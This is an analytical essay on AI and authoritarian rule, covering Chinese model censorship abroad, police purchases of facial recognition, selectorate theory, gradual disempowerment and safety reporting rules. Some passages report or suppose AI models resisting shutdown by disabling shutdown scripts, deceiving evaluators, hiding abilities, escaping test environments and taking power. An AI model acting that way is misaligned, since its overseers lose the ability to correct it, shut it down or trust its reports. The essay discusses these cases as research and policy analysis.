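In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Jamestown Foundation, March 2026), Wang argues that Chinese information controls spread as people around the world adopt Chinese models. These models are cheap, and the most successful have open weights, so developers in poorer countries can build on them. Wang cites a Chinese newspaper's report that Chinese models accounted for more than half of the world's token use in February 2026 (tokens are the units of text that models process). That figure is uncertain because nobody can measure how much people use private copies.

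Wang's most striking example is a chatbot in Uganda that local developers built on Alibaba's Qwen-3. The China Media Project, a research group, found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's views on China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. This is only one chatbot, and its developers may have contributed to the softened criticism. But the experiment by Liu and colleagues makes the example more believable, because the Chinese models refused 24% of political requests set in a foreign democracy, while the American models refused almost none.

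ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that censorship has not stopped DeepSeek and other Chinese models from competing with Western ones. Many observers had expected it to when Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023. The Taiwan experiment suggests the reason is that developers can add political restrictions without making a model noticeably worse at anything else. Someone who uses Kimi to fix software may never encounter these restrictions.

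Both claims can be true, because censorship that put foreign users off would have little chance to spread. The disagreement is over how many of the people who build on Chinese models remove the restrictions, and how thoroughly. Perplexity showed that a skilled company can remove the refusals. But Wang cites another China Media Project study, which found that some companies using a DeepSeek model abroad tried to remove its bias and failed, while others didn't try.

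A bank that wants a model to summarise contracts has no reason to pay to retrain it to discuss Tiananmen. The developer of a chatbot for schools has a much better reason, but may have less money and may not know there is a problem. Stock answers make the problem harder to notice than refusals do, because a fluent paragraph about Taiwan's place in China could pass for ordinary information.

On balance, Wang is right that Chinese models carry censorship abroad, though less reliably than "built-in controls" suggests. Foreigners who use a Chinese company's own app or online service are subject to the effects of the training data, the later training and the filters. Those who use an unmodified download escape only the filters. Those who use a derived model may get nearly all of the censorship or almost none, depending on how its makers changed the original. The slant from state media is the hardest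 part to remove, but American models have some of it too, so switching to one would not fully solve the problem.

Beijing also has less influence over foreign users than over users at home. After a protest, for example, it can order a Chinese company to change its filters overnight, but it can't change a copy of a model that is already running in Kampala. That copy will keep giving the answers that suited Beijing when its developer released it.

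## How police demand for AI feeds surveillance and the companies that supply it

The Chinese state restricts what AI companies can offer the public, but it also buys from them. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) argues that local unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, which makes later unrest less likely. It also argues that the contracts give companies data and money, which help them build better products for the police to buy next time.

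If police purchases of AI strengthen both surveillance and the companies that supply it, government spending on repression funds some innovation. Economists have usually expected autocracy to hold back innovation, because inventors fear that rulers will seize what they build and rulers fear that growth will weaken them.

To test each link, the researchers took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They used a finance ministry database to find almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 between public security agencies and facial recognition companies. Chinese companies must register new software with the industry ministry, so the researchers could count the software that 7,837 facial recognition companies had produced.

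### How police respond to unrest

Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by about 18 incidents (one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by roughly 0.7 contracts (about 0.2 standard deviations) in the next quarter. The average prefecture had only 2.4 incidents a quarter, so these figures describe the response to a serious disturbance.

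A fast-growing city might have both more protests and a bigger police budget, without the unrest causing the purchases. The researchers therefore used the weather to test for cause, because a thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but doesn't itself give police a reason to buy facial recognition. If purchases also rise after unrest that the weather helped cause, the unrest is probably the reason.

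The effect was larger by this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But the calculation splits the data at random, and the median result over 100 splits was only 0.24. The weather also predicted unrest well only when combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The 0.24 figure is safer, and it is close to the result of the simple comparison.

Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, which suggests that they meant to use the software and weren't just trying to look busy.

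### Whether facial recognition reduces unrest

It is harder to tell whether the technology works, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings more unrest, and checked whether it had a smaller effect where police already had a lot of facial recognition. Their main estimate comes to:

Effect of protest-prone weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI

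"Police AI" here means a prefecture's stock of contracts by the previous quarter, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is 0.92 with an average stock and 0.69, a quarter less, with a stock one standard deviation higher. Cameras and AI together cut the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run cities buying more technology.

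The evidence is weakest for this part of the loop. In two of the four versions of the calculation, the result for AI alone is statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. Also, although the weather was random, the amount of AI the police had was not.

The estimates also imply that facial recognition limits surges more than it lowers unrest overall. In a quarter with average weather, a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI had only about 0.15 fewer incidents, and adjusting for population cuts that difference by more than half. Limiting surges could still matter a great deal to a government that fears a protest will spread.

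Another problem is that GDELT counts news reports. If police in heavily monitored cities also got better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would look much the same. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that the GDELT counts are close to those from sources such as Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster.

### What companies gain from police contracts

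To study innovation, Beraja and colleagues followed companies before and after their first police contract in a prefecture that had just had more unrest than usual. Before the contract, these companies' software output was not growing unusually fast. The table shows how many extra products they had registered two years after the contract, compared with different groups of companies. The last two columns leave out products whose intended customer was unclear.

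| Comparison group | All software | For government | For commercial customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies without a contract | +10.7 | +3.5 | +5.1 |
| Companies with a contract from another public body in a similar place | +9.8 | +2.2 | +5.5 |
| The same, allowing for company size and contract value | +4.0 | −0.1 | +2.0 |

The first row shows an increase of almost half. The second suggests that police contracts help companies more than other government work does. None of the figures in the third row, which adjusts for a contract's value, is statistically significant, but this adjustment may remove part of the effect, since money is one of the ways a contract could help. When the researchers used the weather to predict where unrest would occur, the commercial gain in the third row was 1.6 products and statistically significant.

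A count of registered products doesn't measure their quality, and the researchers call most of them small inventions. They also found that companies with these police contracts were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with contracts from other public bodies. But this estimate gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, and only 1% of the companies with these police contracts exported at all.

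Police contracts may help companies mainly by giving them data. In 2018 a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could handle at least 30 million faces. A company's engineers can't work for the police and for a chain of shops at the same time, but the same video can help train products for both. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) presents a simple model based on this difference, in which police work increases a company's commercial output if the benefit of the data outweighs the loss of staff time.

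They tested this by comparing police contracts. Some came from prefectures with many new surveillance cameras per person, so the companies probably received more video. Over three years, these contracts led to about 1.9 more commercial products than other police contracts, an increase of 20%, and 2.9 more government products, an increase of 52%. The companies that won them were older and had more capital, but adjusting for these differences barely changed the commercial result. The study measured how many cameras the police had, not what video each company received or kept.

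Some contracts, such as Yitu's with the police, have rules about returning data. A company could still benefit if it could return the video but keep the algorithm it had trained. Ownership of trained models would matter at least as much as ownership of data to a government that wanted to prevent this.

Repression may not be essential to these gains. *AI-tocracy* finds that companies produced at least as much commercial software after police contracts that followed unrest as after police contracts in calmer places. A company's gains apparently don't depend much on why the police buy, as long as the contract brings data and money. A police force that bought facial recognition only to find lost children could presumably help its supplier in a similar way.

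The evidence supports each link in the loop, but nobody has traced the whole loop. The studies do not show that products built with the help of one police contract were better at preventing later protests. Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

### Sales to other governments

A company that develops surveillance products for Chinese police can also sell them abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. China sold to 83 of the hundred largest economies and the United States to 57.

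Chinese sales of surveillance AI were split almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries. But mature democracies tend to be richer, so the researchers used China's exports of other advanced technology, such as robotics, as a benchmark. Relative to that benchmark, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern. Chinese aid did not explain the difference. Neither did decisions by Microsoft, IBM and Google to restrict their own sales, because the Chinese pattern existed before the first of those restrictions, in 2018.

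Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a deal in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. No such pattern appeared in mature democracies or in purchases of American surveillance AI.

Elections became less free and fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI during unrest. There was a similar, though less certain, decline where such governments bought American AI during unrest, so the findings don't prove that Chinese technology makes other countries less democratic. Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control.

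Countries that bought more surveillance were also less likely to become democracies. One of the 21 heavier buyers did, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers. These numbers are small, and a government determined to stay in power would be more likely to buy surveillance in the first place.

The data come largely from company announcements and news reports, so they miss secret deals. American companies might be especially reluctant to publicise sales to autocracies, though leaving the United States out of the comparison gave similar results. In a commentary, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) liken the loss of civil liberties abroad to pollution, because it harms people who are not party to the sale. They call for regulation that lets useful applications spread without helping autocrats.

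### Police AI in democracies

The export data cover only international sales, so they can't show whether democracies respond to unrest by buying surveillance technology from domestic companies. American police, for example, can buy from Flock Safety, a US company.

In a June 2026 study, Sania and colleagues treat authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur under any government. They examined Flock and the three other systems already described, along with Britain's live facial recognition vans and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a predictive policing system in Xinjiang. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its present use, and looked for features that weakened accountability or helped officials punish people.

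They found that these features were similar in democracies and autocracies, though combined differently. They had expected large differences. Police took over data that other parts of government had collected for ordinary administration. Gaps in the law left misuse unpunished, staff ignored rules on human review, and some systems recorded traits that identified members of vulnerable groups.

The similarity may partly result from how the researchers chose their cases. They needed public information in English, which excludes the most secret systems, and they chose systems used for surveillance, policing or the control of information. They also looked for features that enable repression, so their study can show that such features exist in democracies but not that they are equally common there.

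Police in democracies can start a similar loop because they also have data and money to offer companies, but courts and newspapers there have a better chance of interrupting it.

### Whether repression spoils the data

Police can use facial recognition to identify who attended a protest, but not to find out what people think. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* that this is a serious weakness of control through AI. People who fear punishment hide their views, so a system trained on what they say produces a false picture of them. More repression makes the data worse, and rulers who trust the system may be badly surprised.

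Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), a blog post by one of the essay's three writers, concedes that the essay made "plausibility claims". It cites stronger support from Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, who independently made a very similar argument and tested it on quantitative data.

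Officials also hide information from their superiors. *Juking the Stats*, a study of Chinese economic data, explains that rulers use economic statistics to monitor lower-level officials because auditing everyone would cost too much. Those officials then have a reason to make the figures look better. An AI system trained on such figures would learn any distortions that local officials had introduced to mislead Beijing.

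An autocracy can partly make up for bad data at home with data from abroad. Yang and Roberts argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies help train AI that autocracies use for repression. For example, censorship software has to recognise criticism of the government, and people abroad still write plenty of it. Data also flow the other way, which is how Chinese state media came to influence American models. According to a summary of the article on Journal of Democracy's page for Margaret E. Roberts, autocracies "have the advantage" in this exchange.

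One reply to the data problem is that much modern surveillance doesn't depend on people being honest. A camera recognises a person's face whatever that person believes, and phones and payment cards record where people go. *AI-tocracy* supports this reply to some extent. It found that more facial recognition weakened the effect of protest-prone weather on protests, which should not have happened if repression had made police data useless.

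But people can hide what they do as well as what they think. Someone planning to protest can leave their phone at home, pay in cash and wear a mask. Behaviour is also hard to interpret. A camera can record twenty people entering a flat without showing whether they came for a birthday party or to organise a strike. If the software is trained on past arrests to tell the difference, it learns whom the police used to suspect, and those may not be the people who were going to protest.

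The objection and the reply are both partly right, because they concern different tasks. Sensors are good at finding and tracking people the police already want to watch. They are much worse at showing rulers which policies people hate, though the Party relies on surveillance for that too. A government could therefore be very good at breaking up protests and still fail to predict the next one.

### Whether the loop extends to language models and agents

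Self-censorship affects language models more than facial recognition because language models learn mainly from text. A model that sorts social media posts for the police can only analyze what people still dare to post. Private conversations with chatbots might reveal more, but people would become more careful once they suspected that the police were reading them.

Chinese security agencies' use of DeepSeek's models is evidence of demand for language models, but it doesn't show that police demand and company innovation reinforce each other. *AI-tocracy* and the 2025 export study both concern facial recognition. The first covers contracts from 2019 or earlier, and the second covers deals from 2021 or earlier. Sania and colleagues' study is more recent, but it doesn't measure whether police work makes companies more innovative.

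The link from police contracts to innovation is probably weaker for language models. Street video was valuable because private companies had nothing like it, whereas language model developers can collect vast amounts of text from the internet. Police money also matters less. Among the few Chinese surveillance export deals with a known price, the median was $22.5 million, about 0.1% of what DeepSeek raised from investors in 2026. Open weights weaken the link further, because police can use a downloaded model without giving the developer any money or data.

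The loop might instead benefit the companies that adapt these models for the police. A camera maker could add a free language model to its software, so that an officer can search footage by typing "man with a red umbrella near the station". The company that trained the model might gain nothing, while the camera maker would get the contract and feedback from officers, which might also make its next product better for shopping centres.

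Agents could make government data valuable to developers again. An agent has to carry out long tasks, such as checking an application against several databases and asking for missing documents. The internet contains few complete records of people doing such work, but government offices have millions. A developer that could train on those records might build better agents for banks and insurers. But its contract would have to let it keep the data or the trained model, and Huawei's contract in Sichuan forbids keeping the data.

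Researchers could test this with much the same method as before. China's filing system records when companies launch AI services, and the procurement database could show which of them have police contracts. If the loop extends to language models, companies that win a first police contract should then launch more commercial services than similar companies whose contracts come from hospitals or schools. If only the companies that adapt models launch more services, police contracts are still paying for better surveillance but doing little to advance frontier models.

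## Whether AI frees rulers from depending on other people

A dictator needs soldiers, police, officials and political allies to guard the palace, collect taxes and run prisons, and any of them can stall or change sides. Even when a camera identifies a protester, a police officer still has to make the arrest and might refuse. In a country without free elections or independent courts, this dependence may be the strongest restraint left on a ruler. If AI could do these people's work, the restraint would weaken, and some writers on AI risk fear that this could produce a dictatorship nobody could ever remove.

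### Two ways to lose power

Svolik (2012) argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that every dictator has two problems. One is controlling the masses, the majority who have no say in government. The other is sharing power with elites, the generals, party leaders and other allies whom the dictator needs to control everyone else. No court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and those allies, and either side may resort to violence, so neither can fully trust the other.

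Svolik collected data on authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008, leaving out those who died naturally or were replaced according to the rules, such as by election or hereditary succession. The cause was clear in 303 cases.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed the leader | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising succeeded | 32 | 11% |
| The leader gave in to public pressure for democracy | 30 | 10% |
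| An assassin killed the leader | 20 | 7% |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 | 5% |

Insiders, meaning members of the leader's inner circle, the government or the security forces, removed most of these dictators. The figures probably understate the public's importance, because insiders may move against a ruler whom protests have already weakened.

In the Romanian revolution of 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu lost control of both the public and the army. When a crowd in Bucharest turned against him, he ordered the security forces to disperse it. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force against the population. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and a firing squad executed him and his wife after a brief military trial. The protests might have failed if the soldiers had kept obeying orders.

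An army that can crush the opposition can also overthrow the ruler, so even when soldiers obey, the ruler may have to grant them privileges or keep them weak. Egypt's army runs a group of commercial businesses, and the Honduran army won complete control of its own budget after it put a president in power in 1954. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had ousted his predecessor as president of Tunisia, kept his army small and poorly equipped.

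A few dictators do escape their allies' control. Svolik calls them established autocrats and explains that they gain power in stages. Allies are never sure that a rebellion would succeed, so they may tolerate a small power grab, and each grab they tolerate makes the next one harder to resist.

Rules about sharing power therefore hold only while a leader's allies could remove him for breaking them. In China, such rules constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who were first among equals, but not Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, whose following no colleague could match. Svolik's book, written before Xi Jinping overturned the limits on time in office, presents China as a country where leadership changes had become regular, but its theory explains why that might not last.

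### What loyalty is worth

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) explains why a ruler's allies usually stay loyal. It distinguishes the winning coalition, whose support keeps the ruler in power, from the larger "selectorate", the people with some chance of joining that coalition. In the Soviet Union almost any citizen had a tiny chance of becoming politically important, so leaders could easily replace a disloyal ally.

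Suppose a ruler has spoils of R = 1,000 to hand out, such as money and business licences. The winning coalition has W = 100 members, drawn from a selectorate of S = 10,000. If the ruler divides all of it equally among the coalition's members, each gets R/W = 10.

A challenger can promise the same 10 to each member of a new coalition. But the challenger also needs only 100 people and can choose them from 10,000, so someone who defects has a 1% chance of being among them. The expected reward is 1% of 10, or 0.1. In general:

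Expected reward from a challenger = W/S × R/W = R/S

The table repeats the calculation for a coalition of ten.

| | W = 100 | W = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's reward now (R/W) | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of a place under a challenger (W/S) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected reward under a challenger (R/S) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value of loyalty compared with defection (S/W) | 100 times | 1,000 times |

With the smaller coalition, the challenger offers a prize ten times larger, but a defector is ten times less likely to get it. Defecting is therefore worth the same as before, while loyalty is worth ten times more.

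The ruler doesn't have to share out everything. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, shows that coalition members will stay for slightly more than R/S each. The ruler therefore gives up about 10 of the 1,000 units with a coalition of 100, and about 1 unit with a coalition of ten.

A smaller coalition is also bad for everyone outside it. Suppose a clean water system costs 50 units and is worth 1 unit to every citizen. A ruler with 100 supporters should build it, because dividing the 50 units among them would give each only 0.5. A ruler with 10 supporters should give them the money instead, because each would get 5.

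The model assumes that everyone in the selectorate has the same chance of a place in the challenger's coalition, although a general who brings a tank division to the rebels would be sure of one. It leaves out prison and execution for failed plotters, gives no influence to people outside the selectorate, and doesn't allow for a crowd overthrowing the ruler. *Power Tool or Dull Blade*, a critique of the theory, questions whether its main concepts are useful in autocracies where formal rules for changing leaders are missing or don't matter. Nobody can count the people whose support Xi needs. The numbers are therefore only a guide to how incentives change as a coalition shrinks.

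### How AI could shrink the coalition

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators would no longer have to rely on other people if AI that obeyed them could perform the state's key functions. It cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on whether a small group could use AI to seize power. The concern extends to democracies, because people trying to seize a state illegally have needed many others to go along with it, and an AI workforce that never refused orders would remove that obstacle.

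Most of the people AI might replace first, such as clerks and censors, are not in the winning coalition, because no ruler depends on any one of them. A general is in it because thousands of soldiers follow the general's orders. If machines replaced those soldiers and answered directly to the ruler, the general would have little bargaining power left. But if the machines answered to the general, the ruler would be in more danger, since the general could attempt a coup without persuading any soldiers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself warns that automated armies could make coups more likely. Whether the coalition shrinks therefore depends on who commands the machines as well as how many people they replace.

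Elites have good reason to resist this kind of automation. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that rulers are safest with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate (the people eligible to join it), while coalition members prefer to be harder to replace. Generals who expect machines to make them dispensable should object while they still can. But they may not recognize the threat in time, because automation would probably arrive through a series of ordinary purchases, each too minor to seem worth rebelling over. Svolik's account of how a ruler's allies lose power in stages would then apply to AI too.

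Almost all the evidence so far is about controlling the public, and in China even that still relies heavily on human surveillance staff. Facial recognition seems to have limited surges of protest, but that doesn't show that rulers need generals or Party leaders any less. One sign that they do would be a ruler cutting the army's budget and privileges, or dismissing its commanders, without having to offer anything in return.

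### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose their influence without anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people fairly well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions can't function without human work. The paper argues that the second reason is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence".

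Kulveit and colleagues apply this to states in three areas, the first of which is tax. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive, which gives it a reason to pay for schools. They believe that such investment, along with the rule of law, helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later. If AI produced most of the taxable wealth, governments would have less reason to invest in people.

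The second area is security. A government can't do too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from, and soldiers can refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. The third is law, which officials and judges now interpret with some discretion. If AI drafted and interpreted most legislation, the law might become too complicated for people to challenge without AI's help.

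Competition could push governments to put AI in charge of their armies and economies even if they disliked the consequences. A country that kept people in charge might fall behind rivals that did not. Rulers might also find AI attractive because an AI they can control doesn't take bribes or build a following of its own.

Davidson and his co-authors are concerned with a few people taking control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which perhaps nobody has control. Elections might continue, but a president might sign every law only because no human adviser could still check what the AI systems recommended. A dictator could lose real power in the same way.

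The closest existing comparison is the "rentier state", a government that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. It taxes its people less, so they take less part in politics, and it can use the income to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison supports the argument about tax but is less helpful on security, because a ruler with oil money still needs soldiers. Saddam Hussein's Iraq fell to an invasion and Muammar Qaddafi's Libya to an uprising, though both had large oil revenues.

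Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can corrupt one another as well as keep one another in line, and that using one to repair another may only move the problem. For example, if the state supports workers whom AI has displaced, they become dependent on the state. The economy and culture are especially unlikely to restrain the state in China, where it already has so much influence over companies and the press. Chinese citizens may also have more to lose from becoming unnecessary because, unlike Norwegians who lose their jobs, they can't vote against the government.

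Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. They say nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" to stop people from gradually losing influence to AI. The measures would be hardest to introduce under a ruler who gains from needing fewer people.

### Why AI could make autocrats less secure

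In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states govern partly through fear and partly through loyalty to the nation or the Party, and an autonomous AI system feels neither. Officials can't try or imprison it, and it may be able to copy itself or move abroad.

The point about loyalty is weaker than it sounds, because a ruler needs AI, like a tank, to work rather than to be loyal. Developers can also retrain a model that misbehaves, which gives them more control over it than secret police have over an officer's mind. Veitch's argument is strongest if training is unreliable, so that a system behaves well in tests and differently in use. A ruler who had replaced people with such systems could no longer use fear to secure obedience.

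Officials in Beijing already worry about losing control of AI, and the danger would be greater for a ruler who had dismissed most human staff. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it. This would make it easier for an AI system with goals different from the ruler's to take power. Human guards might betray a ruler, but they might also notice if an AI system was about to do so.

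Rulers would also depend on whoever builds and maintains the systems. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), drawing on Svolik, says AI increases what a state can do while making its ruler "dependent on agents and providers". Under the selectorate model, this dependence could be a serious problem even if very few people were involved.

Suppose AI reduces the winning coalition from 100 people to ten, but only 100 people in the country can run the systems. The selectorate then shrinks too, from 10,000 to 100. A supporter who defects has a 10% chance of a place in the challenger's coalition, and an expected reward of R/S = 1,000/100 = 10. To keep all ten supporters, the ruler must now spend at least 10 × 10 = 100 units, ten times what it took to keep 100 supporters before AI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same weak loyalty in military juntas and monarchies, where the coalition and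 the selectorate are both small.

Beijing has reportedly restricted travel by leading AI staff, which suggests it considers some of them hard to replace. A ruler who can't inspect how a model was trained also has to trust the people who trained it, because a few added examples can change its behaviour. Naseh and colleagues found this with questions about Taiwan.

But engineers are in a weaker position than generals. They don't command soldiers, and the police can arrest them. If they stopped work, existing models would keep running, at least for a while. If the weights were open, the state would not need the original developer. The state could also train more engineers, or use AI to do much of the maintenance. An autocracy that rents its AI from a foreign company is more vulnerable, because it can't arrest the supplier.

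Veitch's last argument is that autocrats who justify their rule by economic growth need that growth to benefit people, and AI may raise output while leaving many without jobs. The unemployed would have a grievance but less power, because they couldn't strike. If the state paid their incomes, it could threaten to stop. The ruler would probably be in most danger during the transition, when AI had replaced many workers but the police and soldiers were still human and had relatives among the unemployed.

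AI seems more likely to help rulers control the masses than to free them from sharing power. Insiders account for 205 of the 303 exits in Svolik's data, while uprisings and public pressure for democracy account for 62. Even if AI removed the threat from crowds, a ruler would still be vulnerable to anyone who could give orders to the AI systems.

### Whether such a regime could last indefinitely

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a "stable unremovable totalitarian regime" among the existential risks from AI, meaning those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Kulveit and colleagues also think the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible.

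A regime can be very hard to remove without being permanent. Suppose a dictatorship has a 5% chance of ending in any year. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.5%, the chance of lasting a century would rise to about 61%, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be below 1%. These figures are invented, but they show that even a tenfold cut in the yearly risk would not make the regime permanent; the risk would have to fall almost to zero and stay there.

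A ruler with nothing to fear from allies could still lose power in other ways. Svolik's established autocrats had reached that position, yet foreign troops removed Saddam, an uprising removed Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. AI might have helped against the uprising, but it would help less against a foreign enemy with equally good AI. Permanent rule is therefore most plausible if one regime dominates the whole world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers that extreme, in which a single country, company or person holds almost all global power.

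Death is the hardest of these dangers to avoid. A ruler who names an heir creates a rival, and one who doesn't may leave behind a fight over who commands the systems. Either way, the problem of sharing power returns. AI might instead keep enforcing a dead ruler's orders, since software does not age. But those orders would eventually have to cover situations the ruler never imagined. If people decided what the orders meant, they would have real power and could disagree with one another. If the AI decided, the regime would become rule by AI, which might be just as hard to end.

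A regime that lasts for generations is therefore much more plausible than one that lasts forever. A permanent regime would need reliable AI, replaceable engineers, a way to manage succession and no serious foreign rival, all at the same time. We can't rule one out from history, however, because every dictatorship in Svolik's data depended on human soldiers and officials, and none shows how long a regime could last without them.

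## How safety problems are found, reported or hidden

A ruler who replaces officials with AI needs to know when the AI goes wrong, and so do the people it governs. Suppose an engineer testing a new model finds that it rewrites the script meant to shut it down. The engineer tells a manager, who must decide whether to delay the launch, inform the regulator or publish the result. Both may lose something by reporting the problem.

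Companies in countries with a free press and independent courts also have reasons to keep quiet about safety problems, but other people there gain from exposing them. A journalist gets a story, a lawyer may win damages, and an outside evaluator builds a reputation by catching what the company missed. Most of these people are absent, or have to be careful, where the state regulates, funds and depends on the developer. The official who receives an engineer's report may have approved the model's filing, and may work for a city that owns shares in the company and uses the model in its own offices, so disclosure could hurt the official as well as the company.

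People in China can sue AI companies, but proof of harm isn't enough. The Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI, so a company is liable only if it was also at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Official commentary says developers of more autonomous systems owe users greater care. Many democracies have similar rules. But lawsuits do little to expose a problem like the engineer's, because nobody has been hurt yet and the evidence is in the company's own test records.

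### Evidence from epidemics and accidents

Some authoritarian governments have greatly under-reported deaths from COVID-19. In *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak collected death records from 103 countries and territories. They estimated how many more people had died than would have in normal times, and compared this with each government's count of COVID-19 deaths. Many governments had counted accurately, but Nicaragua, Russia and Uzbekistan had reported far too few deaths, and in Tajikistan excess deaths were about a hundred times the official count.

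Governments can also undercount unintentionally when they have few tests, which may explain part of the gap in a country as poor as Tajikistan. This explanation is weaker for Russia, which tested on a large scale. The study does not cover China.

Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang give more direct evidence on Chinese officials in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). In 2004 the central government began setting ceilings on accidental deaths for each province, and officials who exceeded them damaged their chances of promotion. Reported deaths were then just below the ceiling much more often than just above it. Real deaths would be unlikely to follow that pattern, so officials were probably adjusting the figures. The ceilings were meant to reduce deaths, but they also gave local officials a reason to hide them, much as the hope of promotion gave Wuhan's mayor a reason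 to silence doctors.

China's filing standard for chatbots could create the same temptation. A developer whose model scores 89% on a test with a 90% pass mark has a strong reason to look at the borderline answers again. If regulators published the scores, a cluster just above 90% would suggest that developers were doing this.

A dangerous AI model can be easier to hide than an epidemic, because a model can deceive its testers without causing deaths or leaving bereaved families. But anyone abroad can download and examine an open model, as Naseh and colleagues did with DeepSeek's R1, whereas foreign doctors could not simply enter a Wuhan hospital. The evidence on deaths therefore applies best to unreleased models and to closed systems that only the police or the army use.

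### Which Chinese rules are binding

China has binding rules on what chatbots may tell the public, but mostly guidance on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, where people can no longer steer, correct or shut down an AI system. The table shows the situation in late 2026.

| Measure | Binding | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Measures and filing (2023) | Yes | Mainly content and data |
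| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Yes, but no new duties for AI developers | AI in general terms |
| Cybersecurity incident reporting rules (2025) | Yes | Serious attacks, breakdowns and data leaks |
| AI emergency-response guide | No | Three types of AI incident, at four levels of severity |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | No | Most AI risks, including loss of control |
| Industry safety commitments | No | Testing and risk management |

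The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It added a clause on AI but no new binding duties, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing research organisation Concordia AI. The newsletter also describes the emergency-response guide.

The incident reporting rules, in force since November 2025, are much stricter. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cybersecurity incident within one hour, and most other companies within four. A leak of more than a million people's personal data, for example, counts as serious. These deadlines would apply if an AI agent broke into a hospital's servers, but probably not if a developer's own tests showed that a model was hiding its abilities. The reports go to officials, who decide what to make public.

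California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, is broader but allows more time for reporting. Large developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those reports are also confidential. But the law requires developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The Star quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, as saying that China's rules focus more on information control and data protection.

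The most detailed Chinese document on loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, writes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its second version, published in September 2025, introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious" (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). It was not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it might show which technical standards, and possibly regulations, would come next.

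Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models may take permissions they were not given, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, and others that escaped a test environment and broke into real systems outside it to improve their scores.

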